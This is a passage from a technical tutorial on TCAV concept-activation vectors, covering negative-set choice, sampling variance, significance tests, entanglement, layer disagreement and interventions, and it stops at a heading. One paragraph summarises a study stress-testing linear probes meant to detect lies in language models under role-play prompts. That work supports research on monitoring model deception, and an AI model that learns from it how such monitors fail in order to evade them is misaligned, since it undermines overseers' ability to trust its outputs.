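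The study used these probes to detect a concept and did not measure sensitivities. The look-alikes made up only about 3% of the negatives, but they had a large effect because the classifier has to place them on the correct side of the boundary. In a difference of means, they would move the negatives' average only about 3% of the way towards their own average, so hard negatives should make up most or all of the negative set.

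Such a set can overcorrect. In the earlier example, kitchens appeared in 60% of the photographs of women and 20% of the photographs of men. This gave the direction (2, 0, 0.4) and a TCAV score of 1, although the apron logit did not depend on gender. If the analyst uses only photographs of men in kitchens, the direction becomes (2, 0, −0.4) and the score falls to 0. The sensitivity is correctly zero only if kitchens appear in 60% of both sets.

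Hard negatives are also useful for testing an already fitted direction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work that differed mainly in their training data. They asked three language models factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. The collection has 8,916 answers and covers 15 such roles.

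At first, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed the normal one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team therefore also placed the true answers after the role-play prompt. These are hard negatives for a direction from honest answers to lies, because they follow the same prompt as the lies. Many of the probes did poorly on this test.

Three further tests separated truth from things that usually go with it: how likely the model is to give an answer, whether the answer agrees with the beliefs of the character it plays, and whether the answer follows instructions. In one example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square ones. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe trained on simple facts and on answers that conflicted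 with instructions passed all three. The probes differed in both their positive and negative examples, so the results show that the training data as a whole matters, but do not isolate the effect of the negatives.

### A procedure for choosing

Before collecting negatives, the analyst should state the intended contrast in one sentence that names the starting point, the concept and what should stay the same. For the apron class, the analyst could write "from men to women, in the same kinds of scenes". "The effect of gender" is too vague, because either photographs of men or random photographs could serve as its negatives.

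The sentence describing the comparison determines the negative set. "From a typical training picture to a striped one" requires random training inputs, "from regular to irregular vessels" requires a rival concept, and "from men to women, in the same kinds of scenes" requires matched photographs. If the ideal set is not available, the analyst should choose the closest one and state how it differs from the ideal. The analyst should choose the set before computing any TCAV scores, because afterwards it is easy to keep the negatives that give the expected result.

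The analyst should then repeat the test with at least one other negative set that a critic could reasonably have chosen. A new random draw from the same pool is not enough. If the first set was matched photographs of men, a good alternative would be random photographs of men from the training data, because comparing the two results would show how much the matching matters. The concept examples, layer and fitting method should stay the same, so that only the negatives can explain a difference.

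If the two scores disagree, the difference between the two sets' averages shows what to investigate. In the apron example, this was the presence of a person. If the scores agree, the result is less likely to depend on the choice of negative set, but both sets may still be unsuitable, as they were in the melanoma study. The analyst should therefore also check each direction's accuracy and its similarity to the directions for related concepts.

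Analysts should publish both scores, even if one is inconvenient. For each negative set, they should also report the source, the selection method, the number of examples and roughly what share of them showed the concept. "Female: 0.8 against random photographs without people, 0.4 against photographs of men" takes up little more space than "Female: 0.8", and it shows that the apron logit does not consistently rise from men towards women.

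## How many negatives and how many repeated runs

Two analysts who choose the same kind of negative still draw different examples, so they fit different directions and may report different scores. They can reduce this variation by using more negatives in one fit, or by repeating the fit with new negatives and averaging the scores. Researchers disagree about which makes better use of a limited number of negatives.

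### How quickly the direction settles

The difference of means shows why larger samples help. If the concept examples stay the same, only the negatives' average changes from draw to draw. The variance of an average of *N* independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by *N*, so adding up the variances of all the direction's coordinates gives

Var(*v*) = *V*/*N*

where *V* is the sum of the negatives' variances in every unit. Ten times as many negatives cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

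Wenkmann and Garreau prove that penalised logistic regression follows the same 1/*N* rule once *N* is large. Their proof needs conditions on the negatives like those for Owen's limit. Some negatives must lie beyond the concept's average in every direction, and extreme values must be rare. The proof also assumes that the constant *b* falls at a steady rate as *N* grows and that the vector *w* approaches a fixed vector. Because of this last assumption, the theorem gives the rate at which the direction settles without proving that it settles. They also derive the 1/*N* rate for SVMs and a 1/*N* upper bound for concept activation regions. The SVM result is less useful because the concept examples drop out of the objective in the large-*N* limit.

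Concept sensitivity follows the same rule, because it is the dot product of the direction and a gradient that does not depend on the negatives. For the difference of means, its variance is σ²/*N*, where *g* is the gradient and σ² is the variance of *g* · *z* over the negatives' activations *z*. If σ is 2, the sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.2 with 100 negatives and 0.1 with 400.

The rule leaves out the variation that comes from the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues show that if two analysts each collect their own striped pictures, the variance of the difference of means is *V*_C/*n*_C + *V*/*N*, where *n*_C is the number of concept examples and *V*_C is their total variance. If both sets have the same total variance and the analyst has 50 concept examples, the direction's variance is 0.04*V* with 50 negatives and 0.022*V* with 500. It can't fall below 0.02*V* without more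 concept examples. In a separate experiment by Wenkmann and Garreau, the directions generally became steadier as the number of concept examples grew.

### Borderline inputs

The TCAV score counts signs, which can keep changing after the direction has almost settled. Let μ be an input's sensitivity along the direction that the fits approach as *N* grows. With *N* negatives, the measured sensitivity roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√*N*, so the probability that it is positive is

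Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

For a photograph with μ/σ = 0.05, the sensitivity is positive in 56% of fits with 10 negatives, 81% with 300, and 99.9% with 3,600. Going from 10 to 300 negatives divides the variance of the sensitivity by 30, but the variance of its sign only falls from 0.25 to 0.16. This second variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the sensitivity is positive. If μ is exactly zero, the sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative at any *N*.

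Adding more photographs of the class does not solve this, because their sensitivities are all measured along the same concept direction. If a draw of negatives pushes the sensitivity for one photograph below zero, it tends to do the same for similar photographs. In the extreme case where the later layers are linear, every photograph has the same gradient, so all the sensitivities change sign together. With μ/σ = 0.05 and 400 negatives, about one analyst in six would then report a TCAV score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, however many zebra photographs they used.

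Wenkmann and Garreau's "intuition" is that the score's variance often stops falling because of borderline inputs. But only inputs with μ = 0 keep flipping forever. An input with μ close to zero eventually stops, though it may take thousands of negatives. If a class's sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, the share of inputs that still flip shrinks as *N* grows, and the score's variance should keep falling. A plateau between 10 and 300 negatives may therefore be temporary.

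### Experiments with 10 to 300 negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau varied *N* from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 directions, each with its own random negatives, measured how much the directions and scores varied, and repeated the procedure ten times. They tested image classifiers with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", an income predictor with "male" and "female", and two language models with positive, negative and neutral adjectives. They also tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which combine images with text. CLIP has no class logits, so they measured how the concept changed the similarity between a zebra picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra".

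They report that the direction's variance fell approximately as 1/*N* in all these models, while the score's variance stayed roughly constant in most settings. The curves they fitted are less uniform. Each has the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the variance that would remain with unlimited negatives. The table shows how many times smaller the variance was with 300 negatives than with 10, calculated from these curves at the earlier of two layers in ResNet-50. If the variance fell exactly as 1/*N*, the ratio would be 30.

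| Fitting method | Reduction in the direction's variance | Reduction in the TCAV score's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 times | 10 times |
| Logistic regression | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| SVM | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |

With the difference of means, the score became much steadier, though not as much as the direction did. With the SVM, the score became barely steadier because the direction did too, so borderline inputs cannot be the whole explanation. The usual SVM solver also adds some randomness, which the theory leaves out, but the experiments do not show how much this contributes.

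The plateau was clearer in BERT. At the later of its two layers, with logistic regression, the score's standard deviation was still about 0.15 with 300 negatives, so one run could score 0.7 and the next 0.55. The standard deviation was even larger in the income predictor with an SVM.

The layer, activation scaling, penalty strength and solver all changed the amount of variance, but not the general trend. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise analysts to recalibrate *N* for each new network, layer or implementation. A stronger penalty lowered the variance, but it also shortens the vector, so analysts should scale vectors to length one before comparing their variances.

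For images, all the negatives came from a single pool of 1,000 pictures. The experiments therefore measured how directions vary around the direction this pool gives, and another pool of 1,000 would give a slightly different direction.

### Averaging several runs

A multi-run score is the average of the TCAV scores from *s* runs, each with its own negatives. If the runs are independent, the variance of this average is the variance of a single run's score divided by *s*. A TCAV score lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, and the standard error of a multi-run score is at most 0.5/√*s*. This upper bound is 0.05 for 100 runs and about 0.022 for 500.

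Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by dividing 2,000 random pictures among increasing numbers of runs. The average score varied less as the number of runs grew. They therefore recommend several independent runs for a stable score, and suggest a modest number of negatives in each. For a stable direction, they recommend many negatives. They prefer to compute the direction as the difference of means, which gave the lowest variance for a given computing time in the income predictor.

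Averaging over repeated runs works fully only if the runs are independent. If they draw their negatives from the same small pool, their scores are correlated, and averaging cannot remove the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the variance of the average never falls below a tenth of a single run's variance. The runs also share their concept examples, so a score that is stable across runs could still change if the analyst collected different pictures of stripes.

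### One direction and a smooth vote

Dividing a fixed number of negatives among several runs makes each run's direction noisier. Schnoor and colleagues point out that this affects the average score as well as its variance. With a noisier direction, the sign of a weak sensitivity is closer to a coin flip, so the multi-run score moves towards 0.5. Their method, α-TCAV, uses all the negatives for one direction and replaces the sign count with

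score = (1/*m*) Σ Φ(κ*S*ᵢ/τᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of inputs in the class, *S*ᵢ is the sensitivity of input *i*, τᵢ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across draws, and κ scales how steeply an input's vote rises from 0 to 1 as its sensitivity increases. A sensitivity far above zero counts as nearly 1, one far below zero as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about 0.5. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a κ near zero gives 0.5 for every input. The method's name refers to the slope α = κ/τᵢ.

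With the difference of means, the analyst can estimate τᵢ without any further fits. For each class input, the analyst takes the dot product of its gradient with the activation of every concept example and every negative, and computes

τᵢ² = (variance over the concept examples)/*n*_C + (variance over the negatives)/*N*

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. Setting κ = 1, which corresponds to a slope of α = √*N*/σ, makes the score calibrated, meaning that each input's vote is the probability that its settled sensitivity μ is positive, given the fitted direction. This holds if the analyst considered every value of μ equally plausible beforehand.

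With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), or α = √(*N*/(*s* − 1))/σ, the smooth vote score has the same mean as a multi-run score from *s* runs that split the same total number of examples. For a neutral input, its variance is about a third lower. The multi-run score depends partly on how the examples happen to be divided among the runs, while the smooth vote averages over this randomness in a single calculation. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the score for a whole class also has the same mean and no larger variance if the fitted directions are normally distributed with known covariance, which in practice the analyst has to estimate.

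Since τᵢ shrinks as the samples grow, even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually gets a vote close to 1, so neither setting measures the strength of an effect.

### Four ways to use 400 negatives

An input with μ/σ = 0.05 illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the analyst has 400 negatives and treats the concept examples as fixed. The table compares one run with all 400, ten runs with 40 each, and the two smooth votes. The error column gives the mean squared difference from 1, the correct vote because μ is positive. The last column gives the variance for a neutral input (μ = 0).

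| Method | Average vote | Variance | Error | Variance if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 400 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Ten runs of 40 | 0.62 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Smooth vote, matched to ten runs | 0.62 | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Smooth vote, calibrated | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.083 |

Wenkmann and Garreau are right that averaging makes the result easier to reproduce. The average of ten runs has about a sixth of the variance of a single run. But it estimates how often a fit with 40 negatives gives a positive sign, which is 62% of the time, and 500 such runs would also average 0.62. Schnoor and colleagues are right that one fit with all the negatives contains more information about the sign of μ. The calibrated vote has the smallest error in estimating that sign, although it varies more than twice as much as the average of ten runs.

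The calibrated vote works less well for neutral inputs. If μ is zero, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the value of *N*. One fit in five would give a vote of 0.1 or less, or 0.9 or more, which looks like strong evidence for an effect that does not exist. The average of ten runs would be that extreme only about one time in fifty. Several runs or the matched smooth vote are therefore better for an analyst who mainly wants to avoid reporting an effect for a neutral concept.

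A multi-run score can also hide differences between photographs in a class. A score of 0.62 could mean that every photograph has a weak response, as in this example, or that 62% have a strong response in one direction and 38% in the other. Counting how often each photograph's sign is positive across the runs distinguishes the two cases.

The dispute matters most when negatives are scarce. With 4,000 negatives, the analyst could make ten runs of 400 each, which would average 0.84 with a variance of only 0.013.

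### Bird photographs and the wrong contrast

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labels for species and visible attributes. They kept a trained ResNet-18 fixed, added a new classifier on top, and used the difference of means to fit directions for ten attributes. They used 40, 160 or 400 examples, counting both concept examples and negatives, and scored ten bird classes. They made 250 draws for each setting and repeated everything with three networks. The multi-run score used five runs.

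The ordinary TCAV score varied most from draw to draw. The smooth vote matched to the five runs varied least and stayed close to the multi-run score. The variance of all the scores fell as the samples grew, usually more slowly than 1/*N*, so even the variance of the ordinary sign count did not level off here. The smooth votes hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so an analyst who only wants to rank clearly different concepts gains little from them.

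To judge the votes for individual photographs, the team fitted a reference direction on separate data, using all birds with the attribute as concept examples and all birds without it as negatives. The calibrated vote matched the signs along this direction most closely. However, the team scored only photographs with a clear reference sign, which leaves out the nearly neutral ones, where the calibrated vote is least reliable.

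Attributes are more common in some species than in others, so the first reference direction partly reflects differences between species. The team also computed a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging these differences. Against this second direction, the matched smooth vote generally did better than the calibrated one, and the class-level error of some smooth scores rose slightly as the samples grew. The team attributes this rise to shrinking random error, which left the systematic difference between the two contrasts more visible.

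The difference of means makes this easy to calculate. The expected squared distance between the fitted direction and the intended one is

‖*m*_N − *m*_N′‖² + *V*/*N*

where *m*_N is the average of the negatives the analyst used and *m*_N′ the average of the negatives that the question required. Only the second term depends on *N*. In the apron example, the direction for women against men was (2, 0), but with pictures without people as negatives the fits settle on (1, 1). The first term is then 2. If each unit has a variance of 1 among the negatives, 100 negatives give a total of 2.02, and 10,000 give 2.0002.

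More runs reduce the standard error of the score, and more negatives move the calibrated votes closer to 0 and 1. If the negatives are poorly chosen, both changes make the analyst more certain of a score that measures something other than the intended concept.

### Choosing the numbers

Some applications need the direction itself, for example to steer a language model or to train a network not to rely on timestamps. The analyst should then use the difference of means and as many negatives as computing time allows. To check whether the direction is stable, the analyst can split both the negatives and the concept examples in half, fit a direction to each half of the data, and compare the two. If both fits used the same concept examples, the directions would look more alike than those from two independent analyses. Once the negatives far outnumber the concept examples, adding concept examples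 helps more than adding negatives.

A large imbalance can also make the accuracy check misleading. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 negatives, a classifier that labels everything as negative is 99% accurate. The test set should therefore contain equal numbers of each.

For a score, the analyst should first find a suitable number of negatives per run, *N*. One way is to make a few dozen runs, repeat them with *N* doubled, and compare the average scores. In the example with μ/σ = 0.05, the average is 0.62 with 40 negatives per run, 0.67 with 80, 0.74 with 160 and 0.84 with 400. If the average keeps moving away from 0.5, *N* is still too small. Once it stops moving, the analyst can add runs until the standard error is small enough. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in BERT, 100 independent runs give a standard error of 0.015.

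Extra runs can be quick because the gradients and the pool's activations don't change between runs, so the analyst can compute them once and refit only the direction each time. In Wenkmann and Garreau's tests, fitting time grew in proportion to *N* for the linear methods and to the square of *N* for concept activation regions.

Anyone publishing a multi-run score should also report the number of negatives per run, the number of runs, the size of the pool and the standard deviation across runs. The number of negatives per run is especially important, because two analysts with the same model, concept examples and pool can get 0.62 and 0.84 if one uses 40 negatives per run and the other uses 400. It also helps to report the share of class inputs whose sign changed in more than, say, 5% of the runs, since these inputs are the most likely to change the score in a replication.

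## Checking that a finding is about the model

Repeated runs show how much a TCAV score varies between draws of negatives, but even a stable score can lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. The concept examples may differ from other pictures by chance, the direction may also reflect a second concept, or the result may hold in only one layer or for one training run of the network. Separate checks detect these problems, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work.

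### Significance tests and control directions

The t-test that Kim and colleagues use to discard meaningless directions compares the scores from *n* runs, typically 500, with 0.5:

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (*s*/√*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. The p-value is the probability of getting a *t* at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true average were 0.5. A concept passes if its p-value is below α/2, where α is the error rate the analyst tolerates, often 0.05. Dividing α by the number of hypotheses, here two, is called a Bonferroni correction and compensates for the extra chances of a false positive. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

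An audit usually involves many more than two hypotheses. Testing twenty concepts in each of five layers takes 100 tests, so with α = 0.05 the analyst should expect about five false positives even if no concept has any effect. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0005.

Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of control directions, which they fit between pairs of random sets. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads:

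*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

The subscript 1 stands for the concept's scores and 2 for the controls' scores. Researchers usually make 30 runs per concept and require a p-value below 0.01. The controls' average is often very close to 0.5, but not always. If a fifth of the class's photographs have a sensitivity of exactly zero along every direction, the controls average about 0.4, because a zero counts as not positive. A concept with a score of 0.4 would then look negative in the original test, although its score is no different from chance.

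Control directions that share random sets are not independent. Thirty random sets form 435 pairs, but if each direction is a difference of means, the direction from set A to set C is the sum of the directions from A to B and from B to C. Entering all 435 scores in the formula as separate measurements therefore makes *t* too large.

The number of runs strongly affects both tests. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scores of independent control directions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

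| Runs | *t* against 0.5 | *t* against an equal number of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 11.2 | 3.7 |

The score is 0.55 in every row, a weak result. It is not significant in either test with 10 runs but is significant in both with 500. A p-value therefore cannot replace the score, and readers need to know the number of runs to interpret the p-value.

A small p-value shows only that the scores are consistent across draws. All the runs share one network, one set of concept examples and one kind of negative, so a problem with any of these affects every run in the same way. Suppose an analyst labels 50 random pictures "concept" and fits 500 directions, each against 50 new random pictures. The 50 labelled pictures have nothing in common, but their average activation differs slightly from the average of the whole pool, and all 500 directions include this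 difference.

The problem is worst in layers followed only by linear computation, where every run scores 0 or 1. When the concept vector is a difference of means, the multi-run score of a fake concept in these layers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 90% of fake concepts would pass the original test with 500 runs, and almost 40% would pass Welch's test with 30 runs and a threshold of 0.01. Nicolson and colleagues do not compute TCAV scores in such layers. In other layers the scores are less extreme, but the runs still share the chance difference.

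Fake concepts make a better control for this reason. The analyst can draw 100 random sets the same size as the concept set, compute a multi-run score for each in the same way, and check whether the real concept's score is more extreme than nearly all of the random sets' scores. Extra runs do not make this test easier to pass. If the analyst has enough concept examples, drawing new ones for each run also helps. Neither method shows whether the kind of negative is unsuitable.

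### Entanglement

A direction can pass all these tests and still respond to a concept other than the one in its label. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they control how concepts relate to classes. Each image contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture and other properties, and a class such as "striped triangles" depends only on the concepts in its name.

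The networks were trained on three versions of the collection. In the original, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for "striped triangles" in several layers. In another, only triangles could be red, which gave "red" its misleadingly high score. In the last, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

The cosine similarities between directions showed the association. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the original version and a small positive similarity when only triangles could be red. When the two concepts always occurred together, their directions were almost as similar as two directions for the same concept.

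Nicolson and colleagues attribute the misleading score to the association between the directions, but the example images may have caused part of that association. They built the concept examples from combinations that occur in the dataset, so when only triangles could be red, the examples of "red" would have shown only triangles, while the negatives were random images with all four shapes.

Suppose a layer has one unit for the share of shapes that are red and another for the share that are triangles. If all allowed combinations of colour and shape are equally common, the "red" examples average (1, 1) and the random images average (0.11, 0.33). The difference of means is (0.89, 0.67), so a class output that depends only on triangles has a positive sensitivity to "red", even though the layer represents the two concepts in separate units. If the negatives are instead blue and green triangles,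 which average (0, 1), the direction is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is zero. The version of the dataset where red and triangles always occur together contains no such negatives.

To check for entanglement, the analyst fits several directions for each concept and averages the cosine similarities between the directions for each pair of concepts. The similarity between directions fitted for the same concept with different draws of examples shows how high these averages can get. The analyst should write down the expected relationships beforehand, such as a negative similarity between opposites, because almost any pattern can seem plausible afterwards. The melanoma study failed the entanglement check.

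Some similarities look odd but are reasonable. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative similarities between mutually exclusive concepts in Elements, where each shape has only one colour. The direction for "red" therefore also means "not blue" and "not green". A similarity matrix covers only concepts for which the analyst has fitted directions, so it cannot reveal associations with other concepts.

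Testing classes that the concept should not affect can reveal some of these hidden associations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports TCAV scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A step towards "dog" raised the outputs of dog classes about 70% of the time, while most other classes scored close to 50%. If "dog" had also scored 70% for teapots and lorries, the direction would probably have represented something more general, such as a large object in the centre of the picture. Much of the difference between the fitting methods was a small shift, nearly the same for all classes, so comparing related with unrelated classes removes most of that shift.

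### Disagreement between layers

Analysts often test several layers, and the results can contradict each other. In Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in the fourth of six convolutional layers and a negative influence in the fifth. The shape directions were over 93% accurate in every layer tested, so poor classifiers do not explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the outputs for tigers and leopards in a layer near the output, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity, although accuracy was above 96% in all of them.

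Such contradictions can arise because a step along one vector in an early layer does not correspond to a step along one vector in a later layer. Many networks apply the function max(0, *x*) between layers. A step of 1 raises the output from 2 to 3 if a unit's value is 2, but leaves it at 0 if the value is −2. The same early step therefore changes the later layer for some inputs and not for others.

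Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a part that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier vector. They consider this unlikely in a real network. In ResNet-50, they searched for a later-layer vector that would reproduce the effect of the earlier layer's "striped" direction, but even the best one did not match it fully. The later layer's ordinary "striped" direction did worse than that vector but better than directions from random pictures.

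They conclude that directions from different layers represent different versions of a concept. Scores from two layers can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and a score from one layer is not enough to support a claim about the whole model.

To measure the agreement, they take the share *p* of layers in which the concept's score is above the controls' average, and compute

consistency = |2(*p* − 0.5)|

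The consistency is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5, and choosing sides at random would give 0.375 on average. The mean was 0.841 in Elements and 0.868 in ResNet-50, for 16 concepts and six classes. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases in Elements and 2.1% in ResNet-50, but the consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively. An analyst who tests a single layer therefore has a real chance of picking one whose result conflicts with those of other layers.

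*E-TCAV* (2026) describes variation between layers and between runs as a significant challenge for TCAV. *GCAV* (2025) proposes aligning the directions from several layers and fusing them into one. For zebras in GoogLeNet, the score for "dotted" averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.30 with only the alignment step, and 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05 with only the fusion step. The fused scores varied much less, but their average was below 0.5 instead of above it. Because the method is designed to make the layers agree, their agreement is not evidence that the new score is correct, so the analyst should report the separate scores as well.

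### Dependence on position

Flattening a layer's grid preserves position, so the result can depend on where the concept appears in the examples. Suppose the grid has only a left and a right cell, with one number each. If all the concept examples have stripes on the left, the difference of means is (1, 0). If the stripes appear equally often on both sides, it is proportional to (1, 1). With a gradient of (−0.2, 0.6), the sensitivity is −0.2 along (1, 0) and 0.4 along (1, 1), so moving the stripes in the examples changes the sign.

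To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues rearrange the direction into the layer's grid and compute its length in each cell, which gives a map of 49 lengths for a 7 × 7 grid. Cells with a length near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. When the concept could appear anywhere in the examples, the average map was roughly even. When they restricted red shapes to one side of the picture, or left stripes visible only at the edges, the map was uneven. An even average can hide uneven maps from single runs, so the analyst should also look at some of those.

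If the map is uneven by accident, randomly flipping the example pictures is simple and may even it out. An analyst can also create uneven directions on purpose to test whether the network's output depends on position. For the Elements class "striped triangles on the left", directions for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often did not differ significantly from the controls, so the network had learned where the shapes had to be.

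The analyst can make the map only if they flattened the grid instead of pooling it. In *Probing the Probes*, directions that ignored position gave very similar scores regardless of the fitting method.

### Retraining the network

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so two networks with the same design and data can differ internally. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, examined whether TCAV results stay the same after retraining. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of electrocardiograms. The data came from 84 recordings, each about a day long. The original network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients who were not in its training data.

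They tested three concepts: irregular spacing between heartbeats, the proportion of abnormal beats, and the distance to a change in rhythm. They tested each in an early, a middle and a final layer, and for each of the nine combinations they fitted 200 directions by logistic regression. Each fit used a new random sample of up to 300 concept examples and 300 comparison windows, and was paired with a control direction fitted on randomly labelled windows. They then corrected for the nine comparisons.

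Irregular heartbeats are typical of atrial fibrillation, so a direction for irregularity could just separate windows with the disease from windows without it. To prevent this, the team refitted every direction using only windows without atrial fibrillation. In the original network, six of the nine results stayed the same. Irregular spacing in the final layer changed from lowering the atrial fibrillation output to raising it, one result became significant, and one stopped being significant. The team treats these changes as a reason for further scrutiny and does not claim that either version is correct. The network was the same in both analyses, so the differences came from the choice of windows.

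They then trained four more copies of the network and repeated the restricted analysis. The table shows how many of the five networks had a significant positive or negative association with the atrial fibrillation output.

| Concept | Layer | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular spacing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular spacing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversed |
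| Irregular spacing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversed |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversed |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversed |

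Jennah and colleagues count three combinations as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as unstable in direction. Their rule for replication requires a significant result in all five networks, so distance to a rhythm change in the middle layer should count as inconclusive. Their rule for a reversal requires a significant opposite result in only one network. All four reversals would remain if the rule required two such networks, and two would remain if it required three.

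The results are not pure chance either. If each network's sign were a coin flip, all five would agree in one combination out of 16 on average, or about 0.6 combinations out of the nine tested. They agreed in three, counting the result that was not significant. But the significance tests did not reveal the reversals, because they only compared directions within one network.

Some of the reversals may not reflect differences in what the networks learned. Logistic regression can give a direction the wrong sign when units share noise, and the amount of shared noise could differ between the copies. Refitting the directions with the difference of means would test this without retraining. The study also covered only one network design, one dataset, three concepts and five training runs, so it shows that a significant result can reverse after retraining but not how often this happens.

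Whether a finding needs to hold across retrained copies of a network depends on the claim. If an auditor is examining one deployed network, a different result in another copy does not refute the auditor's finding. But a researcher who claims that networks trained on these recordings rely on irregular heartbeats needs to test several copies.

### Changing the concept in the input

The most direct way to check a finding is to intervene and see whether the model's output changes. The analyst can change the concept in the input or remove the concept direction from the activations, and these interventions test different claims.

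For the first, the analyst needs pairs of inputs that differ in the concept, such as a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph without the stripes. The average effect over *m* pairs is

(1/*m*) Σ [*f*(with the concept) − *f*(without it)]

where *f* is the class output. This calculation uses no concept direction, layer or negatives, so it can reveal errors in all three. Kim and colleagues' caption experiment was an early check of this kind, since they removed the captions and measured the accuracy. In Elements, one could recolour the red striped triangles blue. Blue striped triangles also occur in the training data, so if the output for "striped triangles" stayed the same, the high score for "red" would be misleading.

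The analyst has to decide what else an edit may change. An edit that removes a degree from a job application could keep the applicant's later jobs or replace them with jobs that do not require the degree. Toker and colleagues let such dependent concepts change, while the edits to restaurant reviews in CEBaB kept everything else fixed. The same decision applies to the negatives. Matched negatives with the same jobs correspond to an edit that keeps the jobs fixed, so comparing the TCAV score with the edit is fair only if both follow the same rule.

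### Removing the direction from the activations

Editing inputs can be expensive or leave visible traces, so researchers often intervene on the activations instead. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the standard formula, which subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

Here *v* has length one. For the activation (4, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 4.8, and the new activation is (1.12, −0.84), whose dot product with the direction is zero. The later layers then compute the output from the new activation. The study applies this method to concepts found by an algorithm and checks, across 202 pairs of classes, whether the network's preference for one class over the other changes.

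The formula sets the component along the direction to zero, but inputs without the concept may not be at zero there. If the negatives average 2 along the direction, subtracting 4.8 overshoots by 2, and the output may change because the activation is unlike any real one. Subtracting only 2.8 would move the input to a typical value for the negatives. The choice of negatives therefore affects both the direction used in this intervention and the value that counts as "absent".

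Researchers can also replace one concept with another. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that combine images with text, subtracting an activation's component along concept A's direction and adding a component of the same size along concept B's. If the directions represent the concepts, the model should respond as though the picture showed B. Scaling the change to each activation avoids having to choose one step size for all inputs.

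Removal needs its own control, because any change to the activations may disturb the network. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of language models, removes a direction at every layer so that later layers cannot restore it. It also repeats the removal in a model whose direction had failed an earlier validation. If removing this rejected direction also changed the behaviour, the removal would be disturbing the network generally. For a TCAV finding, the analyst can remove control directions in the same way and compare the effects.

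If removing a direction clearly changes the output, the output depends on that direction, but the direction may not represent the concept it is labelled with. In the two-unit example of cancelled noise, stripes affected only unit 1, the output depended only on unit 2, and the classifier gave the misleading direction (1, −1). Removing this direction from the striped picture's activation, (4, 3), gives (3.5, 3.5), which changes the output from 3 to 3.5. Removing the stripes from the picture itself gives (3, 3), which leaves the output at 3. An analyst who only removed the direction would wrongly conclude that the output depends on stripes.

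The two interventions are therefore most useful together. If removing the direction changes the output but editing the concept does not, the direction probably encodes something else. If only the edit changes the output, the network may also represent the concept along other directions, or the fitted direction may have missed it.

### Comparisons with known effects

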